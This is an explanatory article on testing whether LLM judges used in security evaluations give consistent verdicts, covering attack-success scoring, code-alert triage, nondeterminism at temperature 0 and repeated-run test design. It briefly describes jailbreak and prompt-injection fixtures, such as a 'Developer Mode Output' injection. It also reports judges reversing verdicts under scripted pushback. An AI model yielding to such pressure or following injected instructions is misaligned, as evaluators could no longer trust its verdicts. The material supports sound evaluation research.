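# Testing whether an LLM judge gives consistent verdicts in security evaluation

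## What does it mean to validate a judge in a security evaluation?

In security evaluation, a judge is a large language model (LLM) set up to answer a yes-or-no question about some material, such as whether an attack on a chatbot succeeded or whether a piece of code is vulnerable. A program turns the judge's decisions into a percentage that people use to compare products or decide whether one is ready for release. Validating the judge means finding out how far people can trust those decisions. This requires testing it on cases whose correct answers people have already worked out, and running each case more than once, because the same judge can return different decisions on the same input.

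A judge includes the model's instructions and settings as well as the model itself. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) describes how Microsoft checks the judges in PyRIT, its toolkit for red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The paper's list of what makes up a judge includes the system prompt, the rubric that defines each score, the type of model and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) likewise treats each pairing of a model and a prompt as a separate judge. So a team that rewrites its rubric has a new judge, and the old judge's error rates do not carry over to it.

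### Two uses of a judge

One use of an LLM judge is to decide whether an attack on a language model worked. *True/False Scorers*, a page of Microsoft's PyRIT documentation, gives a harmless example of a prompt injection, a text meant to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's. The reply being judged contains two greetings, one under the heading "Normal Output" and one under "Developer Mode Output". A filter for dangerous words would find nothing in it, but the judge returns "true", meaning that the injection succeeded, and explains that the paired headings suggest someone has manipulated the model into producing a second kind of output.

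Judges also sort warnings about code. Static analysers, which search source code for bugs without running it, raise many false alarms, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) names these as a main reason why developers ignore or abandon such tools. GitHub's security lab uses a language model to review alerts from an analyser called CodeQL. Some of these alerts concern workflows, scripts that GitHub runs automatically when something happens in a project, such as an outsider proposing a change. Suppose CodeQL warns that an outsider could slip commands into a workflow. If the event that starts the workflow is `pull_request_target`, it runs with privileges and the warning may be real, but if the event is `pull_request`, it runs without them and the lab would normally dismiss the alert. The model checks which event starts the workflow, whether the project has disabled it, and whether anything cleans the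 outsider's input first.

At GitHub, a person still reviews the outcome. If nobody does, a wrong "safe" verdict closes the alert on a real vulnerability. *Trusting the Tool* notes this risk for general-purpose coding agents that filter security alerts.

### From stored input to headline figure

For attacks on language models, the path runs like this:

stored prompt and reply → judge call → verdict → attack success rate

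Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, describe the same structure across several vulnerability scanners, the programs that automate such attacks. The scanner sends attack prompts to a target model and records the replies. It then passes each prompt with its reply to an evaluator, which assigns a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. The attack success rate is the average of those labels:

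$$ASR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x_i, M(x_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th attack prompt, $M(x_i)$ is the target model's reply to it, $N$ is the number of attempts, and $E$ is the evaluator, which may be a judge or a simpler rule. The rate depends on both the target model and the evaluator, so changing the evaluator can change the rate even if every prompt and reply stays the same. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the rate as the fraction of attacks that were "judged successful", which may differ from the fraction that succeeded.

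To call the judge, a program fills a template with the case and sends it to the model. The template in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) contains the harmful request, the reply, the question whether the assistant gave substantive help, and an instruction to answer only YES or NO. Other teams also ask for a reason. Burton, Shala and Das, in *LLM as a Judge*, an article from the security company Trend Micro, have the judge return an explanation together with "true" or "false". A second piece of code then extracts the decision from the model's output.

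When a judge reviews a scanner's finding, the stored input is the alert and the surrounding code, and the main reported result may be the share of false alarms that the judge filtered out.

Validating a judge means holding everything before the judge call fixed. Each test case, called a fixture, has stored content and a known correct answer, and the judge receives the same content every time. Some fixtures test jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. One that Biskupski and Kleber print contains a request for help with a fake dating profile for extortion and the target model's refusal, followed by a garbled version of the request and the model's answer, which opens with practical advice. A human labeled it "attack_success". Because the fixture includes the target's reply, nobody has to query the target again. If they did, a change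 in the result could come from either the target or the judge.

A run is one pass of the judge over the whole set of fixtures. A verdict is a usable decision, either positive (the attack succeeded, the code is vulnerable) or negative (the attack failed, the code is safe). A flip is a change in verdict between runs on an unchanged fixture, and self-agreement is how often the judge repeats its verdict.

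Some calls return no verdict because the call times out or hits a rate limit, the budget runs out, the model refuses the task, or the output is unreadable. In one of Biskupski and Kleber's test sets, several models answered "somewhat_similar" where the prompt allowed only "similar" and "not_similar". All of these are skipped calls, and coverage is the share of planned calls that returned a verdict. A skipped call is not a negative verdict, but it can easily be counted as one. For example, *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* counts provider-level blocks and API errors as refusals without calling the judge.

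### Why teams use a model for this

Rule-based scoring is older than LLM judging. Song recalls that PyRIT began with string matching, which treated a password in the output as a leak and the word "Sorry" as a refusal. Such rules run locally, cost almost nothing and return the same result every time, so Microsoft still recommends them for scoring large sets of replies. They also remain common. Erez and colleagues classed 82% of the evaluators built into Garak, a widely used open-source scanner, as rule-based.

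A rule that checks only the wording of a reply can miss whether the model complied, since a model can refuse without apologising, or apologise and then comply. Erez and colleagues compared Garak's own evaluators with an LLM judge on 22 kinds of attack where the two often disagreed. The judge matched the reference labels 89% of the time and Garak's evaluators 72%, though Garak's evaluators did better on four of the 22 kinds. These percentages are approximate because the reference labels came from another LLM, which agreed with a human annotator on 93% of a sample of 200 replies. Rules have a similar problem with code. According to GitHub, the checks that make a GitHub workflow safe take so many forms that no easily identifiable pattern captures them, although a human auditor often spots them easily.

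But human auditors are slow. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied 433 alarms from a static analyser at Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. The alarms covered three common types of bug, such as division by zero, and not only security flaws. Developers spent 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm, and 328 of the 433 were false. The LLM-based methods took between 2.1 and 109.5 seconds per alarm and cost between $0.0011 and $0.12. At the human pace, a scan that produces 300 alarms would take 50 to 100 hours to review, most of it spent on false alarms.

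Judges produce both false positives and false negatives. Song reports that PyRIT's judges sometimes flagged replies that were off-topic or merely sounded dangerous, and sometimes passed harmful content that included disclaimers and polite language.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

With the correct answer stored in each fixture, every verdict falls into one of four cells.

| | Attack succeeded, or code is vulnerable | Attack failed, or code is safe |
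|---|---|---|
| **Positive verdict** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **Negative verdict** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Precision is the share of positive verdicts that are correct. Recall is the share of truly positive cases that the judge marks positive.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

False alarms lower precision, and misses lower recall. In code triage, developers spend 10 to 20 minutes on each false alarm, and missed vulnerabilities stay in the product. Many teams also report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high.

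Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure of a judge when one kind of case is rare. Burton and colleagues give this as the usual reason for reporting precision and recall, since most attacks on their target model failed. If 5 attacks in 100 succeed, a judge that labels every attack a failure is 95% accurate but has a recall of zero.

In terms of the same cells, and provided that every attempt has a verdict, the attack success rate is

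$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{TP + FP}{TP + FP + FN + TN}$$

The reported rate counts every positive verdict, right or wrong, so its numerator is $TP + FP$. The true rate's numerator is $TP + FN$, so the two rates are equal whenever there are as many false positives as false negatives. A judge with ten of each reports the correct rate but is wrong about twenty attacks. These errors may not matter to someone who wants only the overall rate, but they matter a good deal to an engineer who has to fix particular attacks.

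### Three questions in one score

A precision of 80% measures only part of whether a judge's answers are right. It doesn't measure how often the judge answers or whether it would repeat its answers. For example, suppose two hypothetical judges each make two runs on a set of 20 fixtures, 10 of which are successful attacks.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts in each run | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
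| Positive verdicts in each run | 10, of which 8 correct | 5, of which 4 correct |
| Precision in each run | 80% | 80% |
| Recall in each run, where there is a verdict | 80% | 80% |
| Flips between the two runs | 0 | 4 |
| Attack success rate, where there is a verdict | 50% | 33% |

Judge B skips the same five fixtures in both runs, and all five are successful attacks. The true success rate over the 20 fixtures is 50%, but Judge B's figure is 33% because half of the successes were left out of the count. This case is extreme, but Biskupski and Kleber found that some models occasionally refuse to judge harmful material, which is the material a security team most wants judged.

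In the second run, Judge B catches a successful attack that it missed in the first and misses one that it had caught. It also drops its one false alarm and raises another on a different fixture. Four of the 15 verdicts have changed, a self-agreement of 73%, but all four cells of the table contain the same numbers as before. Comparing the two runs by precision, recall or attack success rate would therefore not reveal the changes.

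Coverage is whether a judge answers, reliability is whether it gives the same answer again, and validity is whether it gives the right answer. The distinction between reliability and validity is an old one in measurement theory. Chouldechova and colleagues define measurement validity as the extent to which an instrument measures what it purports to measure. A jailbreak test should measure whether the reply meets the criteria for harm as an expert would apply them, and the judge is only a stand-in for that expert.

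A judge that is right about every fixture in every run is necessarily consistent, since each fixture has one right answer, but a consistent judge may be wrong every time. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such a judge to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading. For example, a judge that says "no" to everything agrees with itself perfectly but never catches an attack.

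Validity also takes more work to check than coverage or self-agreement. Those two require only running the judge again and comparing the output, while validity requires correct answers that people have to supply. Song writes that Microsoft's red team and outside experts spent months writing and grading prompt-reply pairs and ended up with several hundred.

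## Why does the same judge change its verdict on the same input?

A language model generates its verdict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and software then picks one. The verdict can change between runs because the software picks partly at random, or because the probabilities differ slightly from one call to the next. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random picking but not the differences in the probabilities.

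### How the software picks a verdict

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, print the formula that turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{y_j/T}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $N$ is the number of tokens and $T$ is the temperature. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the tokens with the highest logits. At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

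Suppose a judge may answer only YES or NO, and the logit for YES is higher than the logit for NO by $d$. If every other token has a negligible probability, the formula reduces to

$$p(\text{YES}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

and the chance that two runs disagree is $2p(1-p)$. The table works this out for three hypothetical fixtures.

| Gap between the logits ($d$) | Chance of YES at $T = 1$ | Chance that two runs disagree at $T = 1$ | Chance that two runs disagree at $T = 0.5$ |
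|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 50% | 48% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 98% | 3.5% | 0.07% |

YES is the more likely verdict on all three fixtures, but the one in the top row is close to a coin toss. Such a fixture lies near the judge's decision boundary. It might be a reply that refuses a harmful request but then gives half of the answer. Halving the temperature nearly eliminates flips on the clearest fixture but hardly affects the one near the boundary.

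### Verdicts that follow a written reason

Many judges write a reason before the verdict, which gives two runs on the same input many more places to diverge. The model computes each token from all the text before it, including its own output, so one different word early in the reason changes the probabilities of everything after it. The reason might begin "The assistant refuses" in one run and "The assistant describes" in the next. Each reason may become so one-sided that the verdict token has a probability near 100%, with "false" in the first run and "true" in the second. A high probability on the verdict token is therefore poor evidence that the judge would repeat the verdict. If the prompt asks for the verdict first, the reason cannot affect it.

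*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a clear example of late divergence, although the model was not a judge. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Among the 1,000 complete answers, there were 80 different texts.

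The problem may be worse for reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that tiny rounding differences in the early tokens can grow into different chains of thought and change the model's accuracy. Atil and colleagues found that longer outputs correlated with less stable answers. Hard questions may explain part of this correlation, since longer outputs were also less accurate when the prompt included worked examples.

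### When nobody sets the temperature

Some evaluation software leaves the temperature unset, so the provider applies its own default. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) reports this problem in aisev, an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool called its judge without a temperature or a seed (a number that fixes the sequence of random picks), and the provider silently used a temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, disagreement on a single item reached about 50%. On a pass-or-fail verdict that is close to an even split, so a single run is almost useless for predicting the judge's next verdict on that item.

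A small test in a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter their users, shows how much the temperature setting can matter. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a judge score each of 30 prompt-reply pairs five times at each of three temperatures, for a total of 450 calls. They then computed the standard deviation of each set of five scores.

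| Temperature | Mean standard deviation per item | Median standard deviation per item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.01 | 0.45 |

At temperature 0.5, the median variation in an item's score was 0, so at least half of the items received the same score all five times and all of the variation came from the rest. This is consistent with a few unstable cases among many stable ones. The mean scores had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the intended level of sycophancy at all three temperatures.

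The test is a limited guide to security judges. It used graded scores, which can change by a point without crossing a pass mark. Twenty of the 30 pairs were extreme examples of flattery or its opposite, which are probably easy to score. The description of the test doesn't identify the judge, though the paper used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, for similar scoring elsewhere.

Lowering the temperature makes some models' scores more consistent than others'. *Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) had five models from 2024 and 2025 score answers from a company chatbot, with ten runs at temperature 0 and ten at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores fell almost to zero, and the two GPT-4o models also became more consistent. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed, and Haiku's scores for completeness varied slightly more at 0 than at 1.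 The study has a single author and uses private data, so nobody else can repeat it exactly, but it is a reason to measure how temperature affects the particular model in use.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same output

Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit, so the output can change only if the logits change. They do change, because computers round. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and drops the rest, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab gives an extreme case:

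$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

On the left, the computer loses the 0.1 when it adds it to a huge number. A language model does an enormous number of additions for every token, and doing them in a different order can shift its logits slightly. The shift can change the verdict from YES to NO if their logits are almost equal, but not if YES leads by a wide margin. Fixtures near the decision boundary are therefore the most likely to flip at temperature 0 too.

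A graphics processor (GPU) runs many calculations at once, but the software that runs language models almost never adds the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab argues that finishing order, though a common explanation, does not account for the changing order of addition in ordinary use of a language model. Its engineers multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time.

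The lab's own explanation is batching. A server processes requests from several users together, and the number in each batch depends on how busy the server is. To keep the processor fully occupied, the software splits its sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of the additions. When the engineers multiplied one row of a matrix on its own and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, the results for that row differed. So a judge can compute different logits for the same fixture because the number of other requests on the server has changed.

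To test the explanation, the engineers replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical, which is strong evidence that changes in the order of addition had caused the variation. The fix makes the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one.

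### What is demonstrated and what is conjecture

Thinking Machines Lab ran its batching experiment with a model on its own servers, but it calls varying server load the main reason why nearly all hosted models give varying output. That is plausible, but outsiders can't see how OpenAI or Anthropic groups its requests. Atil and colleagues, who tested models through providers' servers, wrote that they could "only speculate" about the cause. Two of their findings fit the batching explanation but don't prove it. Llama-3-8B gave repeatable results on their own GPUs once they left out the usual speed optimisations. A version of GPT-3.5 that they had fine-tuned was also steadier, and they guessed that this was because no other customers were using it.

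Routing is another possible cause. A provider may send two identical requests to different machines, and Yuan and colleagues showed that changing the number or version of the GPUs can change a model's output even with greedy decoding. But unless the provider discloses which machines handled the two calls, we can only guess whether routing explains a particular changed verdict from a hosted judge.

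Providers also update their models. *PromptResponse* (2026), a paper on prompts for coding, cites earlier research in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. A change like this could alter many verdicts at once. It could explain why a judge's results differ between spring and summer, but it is unlikely to explain scattered flips among 20 calls made within a few minutes.

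These causes are hard to separate after the fact. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of medical question answering, repeated all its grading on another day with GPT-4.1 at temperature 0. The repeat used cleared caches, a new project and a new access key, so stored answers can't explain any agreement between the two runs. Some individual comparisons changed between win, tie and loss, though the overall conclusions held. Batching, routing or an update could each have caused the changes. *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) proposes the name "background temperature" for the randomness that remains at temperature 0. The name is useful for describing how much variation is left, whatever its source.

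### How often verdicts still change at temperature 0

After finding that aisev left its temperature unset, Tamba tested whether setting it would stop the verdict flips. The test used 690 calls across two providers, three model sizes and five sampling configurations. A temperature of 0 reduced the flips but did not eliminate them. One or two of seven borderline items still changed verdict even when the settings allowed only the most probable token. If the provider applied those settings as sent, no tokens were picked at random, so the remaining flips must have come from changes in the model's computation.

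Tamba's result shows that flips can happen even with greedy decoding. But the test used only seven items, chosen because they were borderline, so the flip rates of 14% to 29% can't be assumed to hold for an ordinary fixture set. The paper is short and has a single author, and its main value may be that Tamba released the code for others to repeat the test.

Atil and colleagues ran a much larger test on questions with known answers. They gave five hosted models eight multiple-choice tasks, ten times each, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. The share of questions with the same answer in all ten runs, called the total agreement rate, depended heavily on the task. With worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4o repeated its answer on 99.6% of yes-or-no questions about whether a path ends where it began, but on only 50% of college mathematics questions.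 The wording varied far more than the answers. On the path questions, GPT-4o repeated its exact text only 46% of the time.

The models in that test, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and Mixtral-8x7B, date from 2023 and 2024, and none was acting as a judge. Research on safety judges has generally found smaller effects. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) had 11 models of about the same age decide which of two replies was safer. On repeated runs at temperature 0, most models' verdicts barely changed, while those of Llama 3 70B, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o changed by 3.1% to 5.7%.

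Newer judges still change their verdicts on the same input. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI agents notice and avoid risks, ran judges built on Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini three times on 243 items, at a reported temperature of 0. The share of items on which all three runs agreed ranged from 86.6% to 98.8%. Agreement was lowest when Gemini judged whether an agent had detected a risk (its verdict changed on 11 of 82 items) and highest when Opus judged whether the agent's action was safe (1 of 84). Even among models of the same generation, the number of changed verdicts depends a good deal on the judge and the question.

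Other work suggests that the variation is often harmless. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that 1% to 7% of outputs differed in wording under greedy decoding, but more than 99% were equivalent in meaning. An LLM judge decided what counted as equivalent, so the second figure depends on that judge being right. Small differences in wording probably matter less in an extracted fact than in reasoning that leads to a close verdict.

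### Which models still accept a temperature setting

Several recent models no longer let users set the temperature. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many providers, lists temperature among the parameters that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports, along with top-p and top-k, which limit the choice to the more probable tokens. Tamba reports the same change for Opus 4.8. According to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), a developer's blog post, Anthropic's own service returns an error for any non-default value, while OpenRouter ignores the setting. A team that uses OpenRouter could therefore request temperature 0, see no error and wrongly record that its judge ran at 0. The blog post adds that, according to Anthropic, temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs.

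Some other Claude models still have a temperature setting. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) still mention requests that set a non-default temperature on Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports using Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge at temperature 0. It also found that Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, rejects requests with a temperature of 0.

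Published accounts conflict on whether some models can be run at temperature 0. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not support temperature 0 through the services its researchers used, so they ran these judges at the default. Yet *AURA-Eval* lists GPT-5.4 at temperature 0, and Lau lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0. The researchers may have used different services or different modes of the same model, or a service may have dropped the setting without warning. The temperature listed in a paper is therefore the one the researchers requested, which may differ from the one the model used.

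Fixing the seed can make the model's random token choices repeat, but it doesn't control rounding or batch sizes, and Atil and colleagues saw answers change even with a fixed seed. For now, the surest way to get identical output is to run an open-weight model on one's own hardware, with software that adds numbers in the same order at every batch size. Teams that use a hosted judge have to expect some verdicts to change and measure how often this happens.

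## How is a repeated-run test set up, and how many runs does it need?

A repeated-run test sends the same stored cases to a judge several times and counts how often the verdicts change. Five runs will usually expose the most unstable cases, but a case that gets the same verdict five times may still flip fairly often, and even 20 runs leave some doubt.

### Why the target's replies must be frozen

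The simplest way to repeat an evaluation is to rerun all of it, including generating new replies from the target model. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, across four temperatures and five seeds. An LLM judge labeled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests did not get the same label all 20 times.

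Either the target or the judge could have caused a changed label. Larsen could separate the two for some requests, because at temperature 0 the target sometimes returned exactly the same text for all five seeds. Any label change on those requests had to come from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku at its default temperature of 1.0. The judge gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such requests for Llama 3.1 8B and on 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B. It therefore caused the change on at least 9 of the 81 requests where Qwen's label changed at temperature 0. The true number may well be higher, since the check leaves out every request where the target's wording varied.

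Freezing the replies makes every fixture like those 643 and 154 requests, so any flip must come from the judge. Larsen also recommends collecting one to ten samples per request, depending on the temperature. That range applies to replies collected from a target, not to repeated runs of a judge on a frozen reply.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the fixtures, including the target's replies, and store the correct answers separately, where the judge can't see them.

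2. Fix the judge. Besides the model, instructions and settings, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, count the serving system and the parser (the code that extracts the verdict) as parts of a judge's configuration. Where the provider offers a dated model version, use that and not a general name, which may point to a newer model next month.

3. Turn off response caching, which stores a model's answer and returns it again when the same request comes in. With caching on, five runs may be one call and four copies, and the judge will look perfectly consistent. Prompt caching can stay on, because it only saves the work of processing a long prompt and the model still generates a new answer.

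4. Make the calls independent. Each call starts a new conversation that contains no earlier verdict. Finish one run over the whole set before starting the next, so that the calls on any one fixture are spread out in time. Five calls sent in the same second may meet the same server load and vary less than calls made over a day.

5. Store every raw output, along with the time, the settings, the model name that the provider returned and any error message.

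Raw outputs matter because the verdict in a results table has already passed through a parser. Larsen's parser took the first appearance of "refuse", "partial" or "comply" in the judge's output, ignoring capitalization. An output that began "The assistant did not refuse" would therefore have counted as a refusal. The judge's reasoning and its verdict can also disagree. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) found in early tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning was often inconsistent with the score it returned, so they replaced it with Claude Opus 4.5 for that part of their study. With the raw outputs, a team can check whether a verdict flipped because the judge assessed the case differently or only because it made an error in the last line.

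### Identical repeats, reworded inputs and pushback

A judge that passes this test gives the same verdict when it gets the same input repeatedly. It might still change its verdict if someone rewords the input or argues with it, so those cases need separate tests with separate results.

The Judge Reliability Harness, an open-source library from the research organisation RAND, uses separate tests for them. One sends a judge exact duplicates of an item. Others change only the layout of a reply, paraphrase it, or make it longer or shorter without changing its content. Another rewrites the reply so that the correct label reverses, and a good judge should then change its verdict.

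Dev and colleagues tried the library on four judges, using ten items each from HarmBench and FORTRESS, two sets of harmful requests. The table shows the four judges' average scores.

| Test | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | 68% | 83% |
| Layout changes (three kinds) | 50% to 62% | 73% to 83% |
| Paraphrase | 72% | 58% |
| Longer reply | 77% | 65% |
| Reversed label | 63% | 50% |

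The scores in the top row measure how often the judge matched the expected label, not how often it agreed with itself. A judge that gave the same wrong verdict on every duplicate would score zero, despite perfect self-agreement. This may be why duplicates scored lower than paraphrases on HarmBench, which would be very odd if both figures measured stability. Chance is another possible reason, since ten items is a very small sample. To get self-agreement from the same data, a team would have to compare each judge's verdicts on the duplicates with one another.

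The Wiggle Framework, introduced in Meta's paper *Jagged Judges* (2026), compares a judge with itself. The paper tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 14 judging tasks. Each judge first gave a baseline verdict, and the researchers then counted the later verdicts that differed from it. They used temperature 0 for every model that accepted the setting.

Over ten identical repeats, the rate of verdict changes ranged from 1.1% for Claude 4.6 Opus to 11.7% for Grok-4.1 Reasoning. The researchers also ran ten trials with a random 64-character string added to the instructions, which told the judge to ignore it. All nine models changed their verdicts more often with the string, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet's rate rose from 2.1% to 5.7%. Adding a random string to get around a cache can therefore inflate the measured rate, because the calls are no longer identical repeats.

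Pushback had a much larger effect. The researchers replied to each verdict with scripted objections for ten turns, such as a claim that three independent reviewers had all disagreed. Depending on the model, 25% to 71% of verdicts changed. When another language model wrote the objections and adapted them to the judge's answers, the range was 62% to 91%. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most stable of the nine without pushback, changing an average of 2% of its verdicts across the repeats, the random strings and a test that swapped the order of two arguments, but it changed 44% under sustained scripted objections.

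Most security judges evaluate each case once and receive no objections, so the identical repeats are the relevant test for them, as *Jagged Judges* notes. Testing with pushback matters if a verdict can be challenged, for example by a coding agent whose code the judge flagged.

The effect of rewording is harder to separate from randomness, because a single call with each wording mixes the two. Feng and colleagues had judges choose the better of two answers, using 48 wordings of the instructions and several calls with each. When they lowered the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0, the chance that two identical calls disagreed fell from 35% to 0.6%, but the disagreement due to wording rose from 1.1 to 5.4 percentage points.

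The formula for temperature implies that lowering it makes repeated verdicts more consistent but can also widen the difference between prompt wordings. Suppose one wording makes YES somewhat more likely than NO, and another does the reverse. At temperature 1, both wordings produce a mixture of verdicts, which partly hides the difference between them. At a temperature near 0, the first wording almost always produces YES and the second almost always produces NO. Repeating either wording would make the judge look stable, even though its verdict depends on which wording the team chose.

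A team testing the effect of rewording should therefore also run each wording more than once. Feng and colleagues checked this with a control in which the supposedly different wordings were identical, so the true effect of wording was zero. With only two calls per wording, the usual calculation gave an effect of 4 percentage points. Their correction, which compares only separate calls with one another, brought the estimate close to zero.

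### Clear and borderline fixtures

The average flip rate depends heavily on which fixtures a team picks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which of two answers was better. Each judge compared the answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same task. The rate was 2.9% on the 14 most stable tasks and 23.6% on the other 15. If one task in ten had come from the less stable group, instead of about half, the average would have been 5%.

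Both averages are correct, but each applies only to its own mix of cases. *Jagged Judges* shows the same effect on safety cases. The researchers deliberately picked borderline items. When they repeated one task with a random sample, the share of verdicts that changed under scripted pushback was 5 to 13 percentage points lower.

A fixture set needs both clear and borderline cases. Clear cases, such as a flat refusal or a textbook SQL injection, show whether the judge is stable on ordinary work, and a verdict that changes between runs on one of them is a serious warning. Borderline cases show where the judge becomes unstable. A team should report the two groups separately or weight them by how often each occurs in real use.

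Before running the judge, the team also has to decide which fixtures are borderline. Yagubyan sorted the tasks by their flip rates, which is fine for describing the results but guarantees that the "hard" group looks unstable. Disagreement between human labelers is a better guide. In one set of safety cases in *Jagged Judges*, scripted claims of consensus changed 37% of yes-or-no verdicts where the human labelers had split two to one, and 27% where they had been unanimous. Those figures are for pushback, but split cases also seem likely to flip more when the judge is simply rerun.

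Partial answers make good borderline fixtures, and the rubric must specify whether to count them as compliance or refusal. With three labels, an average of 25% of Larsen's requests changed label at least once. Counting partial answers as compliance reduced this to 18%, and counting them as refusals reduced it to 11%. These figures include changes in the target's replies, but they show how much a scoring rule can affect apparent stability.

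The fixtures should also include replies from every target model that the judge will grade. Larsen's judge was much less consistent on identical Qwen replies than on identical Llama replies, so a test on Llama replies alone would have greatly overstated its consistency.

### What unanimous verdicts can tell

Let $p$ be the chance that the judge returns a positive verdict on a particular fixture. If the calls are independent, the chance that all $K$ runs are positive is $p^K$, and the chance that all are negative is $(1-p)^K$. The chance that the runs are unanimous is the sum:

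$$P(\text{unanimous}) = p^K + (1-p)^K$$

If the judge returns "vulnerable" 90% of the time on a piece of code, the probability that three runs all agree is 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%. Three runs, the default in Microsoft's PyRIT, would therefore miss the inconsistency nearly three times out of four.

| Runs ($K$) | Unanimous if $p = 0.99$ | Unanimous if $p = 0.9$ | Unanimous if $p = 0.7$ | Highest plausible rate of the other verdict after $K$ unanimous runs |
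|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 73% | 37% | 63% |
| 5 | 95% | 59% | 17% | 45% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 3% | 26% |
| 20 | 82% | 12% | under 0.1% | 14% |

The last column answers the opposite question: if the verdicts were unanimous, how often might the judge still return the other one? Call that unknown rate $q$. The chance of never seeing the other verdict in $K$ runs is $(1-q)^K$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

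$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/K}$$

A judge that returned "safe" in five runs out of five could therefore have a minority-verdict rate as high as 45%, nearly a coin toss. Ten runs lower the bound to 26% and 20 runs to 14%. For larger K, the number of runs, the bound is roughly $3/K$, so a bound of 5% requires 59 runs and a bound of 1% requires 299. These are worst cases, and most fixtures with five identical verdicts are probably much steadier, but five runs aren't enough to show that for any particular fixture.

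Repeated runs give a tighter estimate for the whole set than for any one fixture. If 20 fixtures each get five identical verdicts, the judge has made 100 calls without a flip, and the average minority-verdict rate over the set is at most about 3%. A team can reasonably call that judge stable on the set, but it can't yet promise that a particular fixture will get the same verdict in a later run.

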